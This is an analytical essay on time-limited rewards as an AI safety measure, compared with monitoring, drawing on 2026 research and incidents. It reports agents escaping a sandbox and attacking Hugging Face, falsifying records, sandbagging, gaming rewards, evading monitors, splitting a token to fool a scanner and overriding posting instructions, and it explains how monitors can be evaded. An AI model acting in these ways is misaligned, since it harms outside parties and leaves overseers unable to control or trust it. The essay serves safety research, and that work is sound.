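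The researchers applied this test at several points during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. In two tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The method gave a sensible result on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. On one coding style, the difference between the copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

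These results suggest that reward can shape what a model aims for, as the argument for a time limit requires, but they don't show how far into the future those aims extend. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post by members of the team, says that current models probably want the grader's approval for its own sake, but that the results would also fit a model that seeks approval to serve a later aim. It suggests distinguishing the two by changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals. A model that wants approval only for its own sake should behave the same whatever it believes about that power.

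The team ran a related experiment with Kimi K2.5, an openly available language model. They trained it on documents stating that developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored very high on a test. If it scored badly on purpose to keep those abilities, it would be acting on a consequence that came after the test. The model did sometimes underperform deliberately, but its written reasoning indicated that it believed the abilities were already gone and was answering as a less capable model would. The scores alone would have looked like evidence that it cared about the future.

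Other researchers have measured time preference by offering models imaginary money. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire that asks people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. They describe the answers with a number k, which is higher for more impatient people. In the usual formula, a sum r that arrives after t days is worth r/(1 + kt) today.

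People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 now. The language models had values below 0.005, which makes the same $100 worth at least $87 now. But the models' patience wasn't stable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a small 4-billion-parameter model less patient and a related 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that most models' choices didn't fit any standard pattern of discounting.

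The same researchers tested whether models could take a deadline into account. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and said that only results before a deadline, set between one and five years away, counted. The small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the ten-year option about half the time, although it couldn't pay out before the deadline. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only some leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A model that ignores the deadline in such a test may have failed to reason about it, so its answer isn't evidence of a long-term goal.

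Choices about money may reveal nothing about a model's own concerns. *EconEvals* (2025) has the model choose on behalf of a user, so it measures the model's advice. A financial adviser who retires tomorrow can still recommend a 30-year bond to a client. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model, asked to explain its answers, responded that it had no preferences of its own and had answered according to how people typically choose. That explanation could be wrong, but it is a plausible account of how a language model would answer a familiar questionnaire.

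Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change Qwen3-4B's time preference directly. They added a fixed pattern to the activity in one of its layers, which multiplied the odds that it would prefer a long-term answer by about 3.4. The opposite pattern shifted its writing towards urgent problems, and stronger patterns made its writing worse. Developers might one day use this method to shorten a model's horizon. So far, though, it has changed what one small model writes about time, and it isn't clear that this affects how much the model cares about the consequences of its own actions.

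### What a convincing test would need to show

Carlsmith proposes training models on episodes of different lengths and checking how far ahead their goals reach in new situations. The engineering firm could train different versions of its design system on scores that become final after an hour, ten hours or a week. Before testing their goals, it would have to confirm that the incentivized episodes were as long as intended. It could do this by analysing how the training updates work and by running a simple problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma, through the same software.

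The test should include actions that affect the future without lowering the current score, because training would not have discouraged them. But a system that cares only about the window is indifferent between such actions, so a single choice is weak evidence of what it cares about. The firm could lead one copy of the system to believe that it will remain in use next year if the engineers trust it, and another that it will remain in use only if they don't. If the system is indifferent to next year, the two copies should write similar covering notes. A consistent difference would suggest that it cares about staying in use.

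The firm would need to make the same comparison for other outcomes, such as the future of its pumps or how much computing power the system will have. It should also vary how many points the system must give up to get a later benefit. A system that gives up 0.1 points for a benefit next year has a stronger beyond-episode goal than one that acts only when it loses no points.

A lack of difference would be informative only if the system had learned the facts, believed them and knew how to act on them. The firm could check its method on a system it had deliberately trained to care about next year. Højmark and colleagues did something similar. They trained models to favour a user, a grader or the company's leadership, and their test identified the right one each time on a set of short coding tasks.

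A more capable system might recognise the test and hide its preference. Carlsmith therefore recommends studying how goals form in models that don't yet understand their own training. This avoids deception, but the results may not carry over to models that do. Researchers studying those models would also want evidence from their internal workings.

The number of trials matters too, because a single attempt to gain power could cause serious harm. If the firm ran 3,000 independent trials and never saw the system act on a later consequence, the true rate in similar situations could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The trials would be much weaker evidence about situations unlike those tested.

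Goals can also change after training ends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that a system could acquire an ambitious goal while people are using it, perhaps because someone gives it a very ambitious task. A system that seeks reward might also notice that nobody is rewarding it any more and reconsider what it wants. If it has a lasting memory or shares information with other copies, a goal that arises once could spread. The firm would therefore have to repeat the test on systems that had been in use for months, with their memories intact.

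## How does a time limit differ from monitoring the system while it works?

If the engineering firm can't be sure its design system cares only about the 6:00 score, it can also watch the system work. Monitoring means people or programs check what an agent does during a run and stop it if it starts to do something harmful. With a language model, they usually also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

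Monitoring is meant to catch an agent that may want to do harm, while a time limit is meant to remove the agent's reason for wanting certain kinds of harm. Suppose the agent could win the engineers' trust with a misleading covering note. A monitor has to recognise the note as misleading before the engineers act on it. If the time limit works, the agent gains nothing from the note, so it has no reason to search for one that would get past the monitor.

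### What each measure relies on

| | Monitoring | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Harmful actions leave signs that the monitor recognises, and someone acts on them in time | The agent cares only about reward before the cutoff, and nothing later changes that reward or seems to |
| When it acts | During the run | Before the run, through training and the design of the task |
| Cost | Computing power, staff on call and false alarms | Developers can't reward the agent for results that arrive after the cutoff |
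| How it fails | The monitor misses a sign, or people ignore an alert | The agent has a goal beyond the cutoff, or harm earns reward before it |
| With a more capable agent | The signs become harder to recognise | The argument still holds, but the seal and the score become harder to protect |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describe the monitoring system that OpenAI presented in October 2026. It works in stages, with the cheapest checks first:

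1. Simple programs look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass on anything doubtful, plus a random 5% of what they clear.
2. Another AI model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions.
3. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened.
4. If the problem may need human intervention, people receive an alert and decide what to do.

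For its most advanced training runs, OpenAI skips the simple programs and uses the AI reviewer from the start. The company is moving towards reviewing these runs at least every 30 minutes. An agent can send out a stolen password in a second, so some harm would be done before the next review.

A monitor also becomes less reliable when the agent can predict what it will catch. Suppose the design system could hide a message to an outsider in 1,000 ways, and the monitor recognises 990 of them. If the agent picks a way at random, it gets caught 99% of the time. But if it knows which ways the monitor recognises, it can avoid detection every time by using one of the other ten. The firm might therefore measure the 99% detection rate accurately on weaker agents and still learn little about how often the monitor would catch a stronger one.

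A time limit avoids this contest over the engineers' 9:00 review, however capable the agent is. But a more capable agent is also more likely to find a gap in the seal, fool whoever sets the score before 6:00, or discover that a score meant to be final can still change.

A time limit also gives no warning when it fails. If the system has a goal for next year, that goal may not affect its nightly scores, but a monitor might notice the system reasoning about it.

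### Harm before and after the cutoff

A cutoff at 6:00 doesn't discourage the system from editing the simulation's results at 2:00 to raise its score. A monitor could see the edit and stop the run.

Monitoring has more trouble with harm that appears only after people use the output. Suppose the system deliberately designs a pump housing to crack after 18 months and never mentions this in its reasoning. During the night, the monitor records it drafting the housing and running the usual tests. There may be nothing suspicious to find until the pumps start to fail.

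A working cutoff removes the reward-based reason to plant the weakness, though not the chance of creating it by mistake.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can attack a piece of software through one particular flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

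Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave each other messages through an internal service for installing software, and they also used it to reach the internet.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated what the agents did and why. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

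Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that its automated scorer would also check how they got each answer. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for about 60, while another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the results closely.

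The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI was using a version that checked only the answer, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

The agents wanted to understand the scorer because they hoped to pass the tasks they were still working on. That motive falls inside the reward window, so ending reward at the moment of scoring would not have removed it. The cutoff would have removed any reason to influence what people did with the results later, but few of the agents seem to have been thinking about that. A short window without a seal would therefore not have prevented the attack, because the agents could reach outside help before the window closed.

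Shorter runs might have made the attack less likely, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they could reason for longer. But the break-in happened less than three days after the main board was created, and the agents didn't have to do all the work within one run. The agent that started the board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. As long as the board survived, a series of short-lived agents could have continued the work.

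Changing how reward works in training might have helped more. In one training task, an agent broke into where a hidden program was stored, copied the program into its answer and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Under MONA, the final score wouldn't have reinforced the break-in, though an overseer's mistaken approval would have. Nobody has shown that MONA works in this kind of training.

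A complete seal would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. BoMAI's room lets no information out during an episode, whereas OpenAI's test environment had an opening for installing software. But a complete seal wouldn't have stopped the agents from trying to fool the scorer from inside. About 7% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined had falsified some of their recorded actions, though only in small tests of the technique.

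OpenAI has since tried to build a stronger seal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, recommends training the company's most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to attack the barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the gaps those models found included escapes from strengthened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Finding such gaps early is useful, but the results also suggest that a seal needs continual testing against agents as capable as those inside it.

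### Agents that helped each other

Some agents in the incident acted to influence what happened after their own runs. Some left programs that would post information about the scorer to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do either.

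The sacrifice was often small, because many volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent agreed to end its run early with a large budget left, but it too thought its chances were already close to zero. The agent that had first proposed leaving programs behind deleted its own just before submitting, because it had decided the possible benefit to the others didn't justify the risk to its own task.

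OpenAI believes this unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents worked together on the same task. If those agents also shared a score, helping another agent could earn an agent reward within its time window. If they didn't, they had acquired a motive to cooperate that a cutoff wouldn't remove. In either case, an agent with its own short window might still respond to what happened to the others.

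### What monitoring would have caught

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these evaluations. The company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

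This is a good result for monitoring, but a replay is an easier test than a new incident. OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the new monitors.

A more realistic test came in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

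An alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. An internal team had already seen an agent use a message board in May. OpenAI didn't begin its full response until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

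### Why developers don't want to rely on detection alone

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

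These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, so they measure Astra's abilities rather than its tendencies. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did better on other tests of alignment.

Fewer flags are encouraging, but hard to interpret when a model has become harder to monitor. Suppose an old model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80 of those cases. A new model would get 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80% of them, or if it misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught only 50%.

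The monitor can also affect what it measures. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, that just telling the model about a chain-of-thought monitor can make it write down much less of its reasoning.

A model may also do some of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. Fortune (2026) reported that a new design used in Astra makes part of its chain of thought unreadable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication that first reported on the design of causing undue alarm, and said the company had limited the design's use. But others at OpenAI are worried about the general trend. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

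OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. ExploitGym provides some evidence that changing what agents try to do can help. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. A time limit is also meant to change what an agent has reason to do, but it works through reward instead of instructions.

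Developers therefore want to show that several measures together are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. The company treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards and doubts that one for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

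The guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI depends more on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's motives. The model needs wider access once people start using it for practical work, so alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important.

A time limit could be part of such a safety case. The pump firm would have to give evidence that its system cares only about the night's score, that the score can't change after 6:00, and that the system believes this. It would also need containment to keep help from reaching the system before 6:00, and monitoring in case one of these claims is wrong.

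### How the two measures combine

A working time limit gives a monitor less to look for. The firm's monitor could concentrate on attempts to alter the simulation, contact with the outside, and reasoning about what will happen after 6:00. It would still have to watch for simple mistakes.

A time limit and a monitor together provide less protection than they seem to if they fail together. Suppose one system in 100 has a goal that extends past the time limit, and the monitor misses one harmful attempt in ten. If these failures were independent, there would be at most a one in 1,000 chance that a randomly chosen system has such a goal and gets a given harmful attempt past the monitor. But a system with a long-term goal has a reason to learn how to avoid the monitor, so the risk could be close to one in 100.

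The firm also has to decide how to use the monitor's flags. If it deducts points for each flag, it rewards the system for avoiding flags, which the system can do by behaving well or by hiding what it does. The ordinarily trained models in MONA's loan experiment hid what they did.

To limit this problem, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend penalising models that try to exploit their test environment, but hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Training then puts less direct pressure on a model to make its reasoning look innocent, though the model can still learn to make its actions look innocent.

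Discarding flagged runs is gentler than deducting points, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the firm trains only on runs the monitor cleared, it still reinforces successful cheating that the monitor missed.

Stopping a run can have a similar effect even if nobody uses the verdict in training. Suppose the design system expects to gain another 0.4 points between 2:00 and 6:00. If a flag at 2:00 would end the run, avoiding the flag is worth 0.4 points to the system. The firm could give the system the points it expected whenever it stops a run, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward compensates an agent for a change of goal. The system would then lose nothing by being caught, but it would also have less reason to avoid misconduct.

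Reviewing the records after the cutoff doesn't create this incentive, provided the review never affects the score or later training, so the system has no reward-based reason to falsify them. But a review at 9:00 is too late to stop a break-in at 2:00, so the firm can use a live monitor for emergencies and a later review to find what the live monitor missed.

The Hugging Face records give some support for this. The agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer, which they thought would read their records and decide whether they passed, but they rarely reasoned about deceiving people. Wijk and colleagues could still read the agents' explicit plans for cheating weeks later. The evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to search the records, and because agents may not write down every reason for what they do.

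Such a review can also be expensive. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days. After paying for a review, a developer would be tempted to train the next model on its findings, which would reopen the reward window.

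## What work can time-limited agents do, and what is given up?

A time limit rules out rewarding an agent for anything that happens after the cutoff, so it suits work that people or programs can judge before then. A program can check a mathematical proof overnight, but nobody can tell by 6:00 whether a company's new strategy will pay off. Most work falls somewhere in between, because some of its quality shows early and some only in use:

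| Work | What people or programs can judge before the cutoff | What shows only later |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the theorem is useful |
| Software | Whether it passes its tests | Faults the tests miss, and whether customers like it |
| A pump housing | Strength, weight and cost in simulation | Cracks after 18 months of use |
| A three-month wear test | Whether the test is well designed | The result |
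| Running a company | Whether the plan is plausible | Profits, and how competitors respond |

The engineering firm can't use anything in the last column as a reward, but can still use it as information. For example, the firm can show its design system photographs of a cracked housing the next night.

Software suits reinforcement learning particularly well. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, explain that developers can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than a robot's surroundings. They find the user much harder to simulate. A test suite can therefore show before the cutoff that a program runs, but not that it does what the user wanted.

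A formal proof can close part of this gap. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes asking models for code that comes with a proof, which a trusted program then checks. His leading candidate for a demonstration is a firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data that once went through dedicated wires. This would be good work for a time-limited agent because, if people can specify which messages the firewall should let through, a program can check the proof before anyone installs the firewall.

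A long experiment is harder, but the firm could divide it between two agents. One designs the wear test overnight, technicians run it for three months, and the other analyses the measurements in a single night. A program could score the first agent on whether its test would detect a crack of a given size, and the second on whether its analysis finds faults that the engineers planted in practice data. Neither agent's reward would depend on whether the real housing survived.

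Running a company is harder to divide into tasks that can be scored the same day. The value of hiring someone today depends on what the company sells next year, which depends on what its competitors do in the meantime. A program can't score the hire tonight without forecasting both.

### Recognising a good plan

A task that lasts for years doesn't need an agent that cares about those years. The agent could write a five-year plan in one night and earn a reward based on how good an overseer thinks the plan is. The overseer has to care about the five years and foresee them well enough to tell good plans from bad ones.

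The cost of the time limit then depends on the overseer's foresight. Suppose the system writes 50 plans for expanding the firm, which would earn $5 million on average with a standard deviation of $1 million. If the results and the overseer's ratings both follow a normal distribution, choosing the plan with the highest rating brings an average gain of about

ρ × 2.25 × $1 million

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the ratings and the real results. Perfect foresight would add $2.25 million. An overseer with a correlation of 0.8 would add $1.8 million, and one with a correlation of 0.3 would add less than $0.7 million.

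These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because an agent rewarded for high ratings will look for plans that the overseer overrates. The MONA experiments didn't measure how much this reduces performance on ordinary tasks.

A five-year plan also goes out of date, so people would want to stop after a few months, look at what has happened and ask for a new plan. This suggests building a long project from a series of short ones.

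### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) is an ambitious design of this kind. It was meant to let people use very powerful AI to end a period of acute risk without handing the AI lasting control. It works in four stages:

1. People and AI services build a formal model of the world and describe, in the same formal language, which outcomes to avoid.
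2. Reinforcement learning finds a top-level policy that does well in this model, and a program tries to prove limits on how badly the policy could do.
3. Representatives of the people affected read reports on the policy and decide whether to deploy it.
4. The top-level policy divides the work into small tasks. It gives them to agents with very short time limits and sets those agents' rewards.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, gives a week as an example of the top-level limit and a minute for the lower one. A one-minute agent might write part of a program, move a robot arm or talk with a patient. As with the laundry robot, its reward turns negative if it fails to stop in time. When the top-level policy reaches its limit, people can start again if they dislike the results.

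A week contains 10,080 minutes, so a single top-level policy could run thousands of minute-long agents one after another in that time. None of them would have a reason to plan beyond its own minute. But the top-level policy chooses their rewards and has reason to plan for the whole week. A minute-long agent that buys a chemical or copies a password may be carrying out one step of a plan whose outcome doesn't affect its reward. The short time limit keeps these agents from forming such plans themselves, so the checks on the top-level policy have to protect against a harmful week-long plan.

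Dalrymple has suggested very different limits for the top level. In a comment on his shutdown timer he mentioned days, but under the original plan, the coalition in charge might choose "some number of decades". A longer limit gives researchers more time to find a better way to align AI, but people have to live with the policy's mistakes for longer. If the limit were a few days, people would decide about a hundred times a year whether to continue. A 20-year limit would add little safety, which would depend almost entirely on the formal model and the proofs.

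### What must not cross the pause

Another reader of Dalrymple's post on the timer suggested a simpler arrangement in which the agent runs for a set time and pauses, and people then decide whether to give it another period. They could shorten the periods as agents became more dangerous. Dalrymple agreed that this could work, provided no training signal passes from the agent after the pause back to the agent before it.

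Suppose the firm is building a pumping station in twelve two-week stages, with a pause after each. During the third stage, the system discovers that the ground is too soft. If it reports this, there is a 60% chance that the engineers will cancel the project, compared with only 10% if it doesn't.

If the firm gives a reward of 1 for a finished station and credits it to all twelve stages, the honest report earns 0.4 on average and the misleading one 0.9. Training will then favour leaving out the soft ground, even though people reviewed the project after every stage, because the shared reward makes the whole project one 24-week episode.

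If the firm instead scores each stage before the engineers read the report and trains on that score alone, the system gains nothing by hiding the soft ground. The firm can still pass notes, drawings and measurements to the next stage, because the condition restricts only where the reward goes.

### When good parts make a bad whole

Rewarding each part separately creates another problem. One critic of Dalrymple's timer asked how anyone could specify a subtask that is useful in the long term without referring to the long term. His example was a skyscraper that will collapse because of a flaw people can't detect. Every stage of construction might earn full reward, and an agent that doesn't care about next year has no reason to warn anyone that the building will collapse by then.

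The risk of a missed flaw also grows with the number of parts. If a building has 100 parts and each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw that its inspection misses, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 63%. Dividing a project more finely makes each part easier to inspect but creates more connections between parts.

Parts that are each safe alone can be dangerous when combined. For example, one design agent might thin the walls of a housing, which is safe at the usual pressure, while another raises the pressure, which is safe with the usual walls. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally describes pairs of agents that are safe on every input when each runs alone, but unsafe when they can send each other numbers. Safety tests on each short-lived agent therefore can't show that the whole project is safe.

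*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations test how agents behave together, even if each has passed a safety evaluation, and that developers set rules for how agents delegate work and share information. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends dividing long work into goals that people or programs can verify, rechecking assumptions at regular points, and limiting the total number of tool calls or total spending. Such limits would help with the pumping station because they apply to the whole project and don't restart with each new agent. They also require more monitoring and more detailed records.

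Someone still has to judge the complete design. The firm could simulate the entire station before building any of it, and score each part by how well the simulated station performs. That would catch the thin walls and the high pressure, but it would miss any flaw that the simulation leaves out, however the short-lived agents are arranged.

Some researchers favor combining agents for reasons unrelated to reward. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a May 2026 preprint, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities, permissions and resources. People can read the messages between such agents more easily than the internal workings of one large model. But an agent with few abilities could still be rewarded for next year's profits, so it wouldn't necessarily be time-limited.

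Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that the agent that coordinates the others could become the large, powerful system that the design was supposed to avoid. They would limit its powers too, or use several coordinators that check each other. They also note that coordination can use more resources than specialised agents save. Dividing a task works best when agents can work on separate parts at the same time, and a single agent may do better when a task needs one long chain of reasoning. Open-ended research and complex strategy may be hard to divide, and these are among the tasks people would most like advanced AI to do.

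### Large enough to save the world

Dalrymple raised a more basic objection to his own timer. An agent with enough time and a wide enough range of actions to save the world could also take control of it. The agent would probably prefer to take control, because it could then keep its reward function in force until the end of its window. If that function is slightly wrong, the agent could do a great deal of damage before its time runs out, and people might not be able to repair it.

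The objection is strongest for an agent that acts on the world directly. An agent in a sealed room, with little time and able only to write, might still design a vaccine that ends a pandemic. But people would have to do the slow work of testing, manufacturing and distributing the vaccine, and they would need to judge the design well enough to use it safely.

The Open Agency Architecture relies on its formal checks to handle an agent that acts directly. Kolly and Segerie describe building the world model it needs as potentially one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods for proving properties of neural networks could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, such checks had worked only in simple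 environments. They also warn that the major laboratories might have to stop developing larger models for a year or more while the plan caught up.

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the plan saying that Safeguarded AI, his programme at ARIA, had largely replaced it, though he still regarded the programme as an open agency architecture in the general sense. In November 2025 the programme was about to fund a team to develop specialised AI that could use its mathematical tools. ARIA cancelled the competition for that funding because general-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway, and it put more effort into the tools themselves.

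The tools now cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems, as well as the control of physical machinery. One reason Dalrymple gives for this scope is that feedback comes much faster in information technology. Fast feedback also helps with a time limit, because the sooner people can find out whether a piece of work is good, the less they lose by ending the reward early.

### What developers are training for

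Companies are moving towards longer tasks, and some are doing what Dalrymple's condition forbids. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a March 2026 Cursor post by Cassano and Rush, describes training a coding model called Composer on tasks too long for its working memory. When the memory fills up, Composer writes a summary and continues with only that summary and a few notes on its progress. In one test, it worked for 170 turns, adapting the computer game Doom to run on an unusual simulated processor, and condensed more than 100,000 tokens of work to about 1,000.

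Each stretch between summaries resembles a short-lived agent that leaves a note for its successor. But Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so the model is rewarded for summaries that help later stretches succeed. This halved the errors that summarising caused, compared with giving an untrained summariser carefully written instructions. If the reward for each stretch ended at its summary, the model could no longer learn what to remember directly from later success. An overseer could rate the summaries instead, but would have to predict which details will matter later.

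More than one company uses the technique. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes such compression in training, and raised the scores of two open models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points. Its developers then used it to train GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

Cursor also trains Composer by giving the current version to customers and converting their reactions into rewards, and it can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but a company with many customers would not want to give them up. For a time-limited agent, customers' reactions count as inspection of its output, so they must come after its reward has ended.

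Jackson and colleagues make a reasonable case for this kind of reward. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real customers complain when their software doesn't work. Even so, Composer found ways to exploit the reward. When Cursor discarded examples with invalid commands, the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and fixed both problems. But customers are much less likely to report a model that has learned to make them too confident in its work.

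Customers now typically react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer on their own. Customers would then give feedback less often, but it would be clearer because they would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Commercial pressure therefore seems to favour rewards based on eventual outcomes, at least over hours or days.

Waiting years for feedback doesn't suit a company that updates its model frequently. A company that releases a version every five hours could release about 1,750 in a year. If it waited a year to learn whether one piece of work had succeeded, the result would describe a model it had replaced long ago. Cursor also needs large amounts of recent feedback, because each customer's reaction provides little information by itself. A company can use long-term profit to choose between products even if it is impractical as a training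 reward.

This fits what Rohin Shah told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. Speaking for himself and not for Google DeepMind, he expected developers to use reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", not a year. He thinks this would naturally produce a model that tries to get a high score by the end of that period, and that a model would need much longer-term goals to seek to take over the world. He considers such goals possible but not the default.

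Shah's argument gives some reassurance about multi-year ambitions, but a month is a very long reward window. In that time, the engineers would review about 30 of the overnight system's designs, and the system could gain from influencing every review. A month is also far longer than the one-day minimum Dalrymple assumed for a takeover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so less than three days after creating their main message board.

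Long runs have already caused trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. On another task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the task's public instructions said to post them on the website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it for limited internal use after adding new tests, training and monitoring.

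In another case, the model split a password-like token into two pieces so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it, then rejoined them. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result. This is a risk for long projects built from separately approved steps. The two incidents don't show that the model cared about anything beyond its task, since it was still trying to finish its work in both.

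*Bounded AI might be viable* claims that the largest laboratories aren't interested in systems that are safe because of their limits, but could become interested if someone showed that such systems give up little short-term profit. This seems achievable for proofs and firewalls, because a program can check most of what matters before the cutoff. A company that sells an agent to run other people's businesses would have to give up much more, and its competitors could train their own agents on the results.
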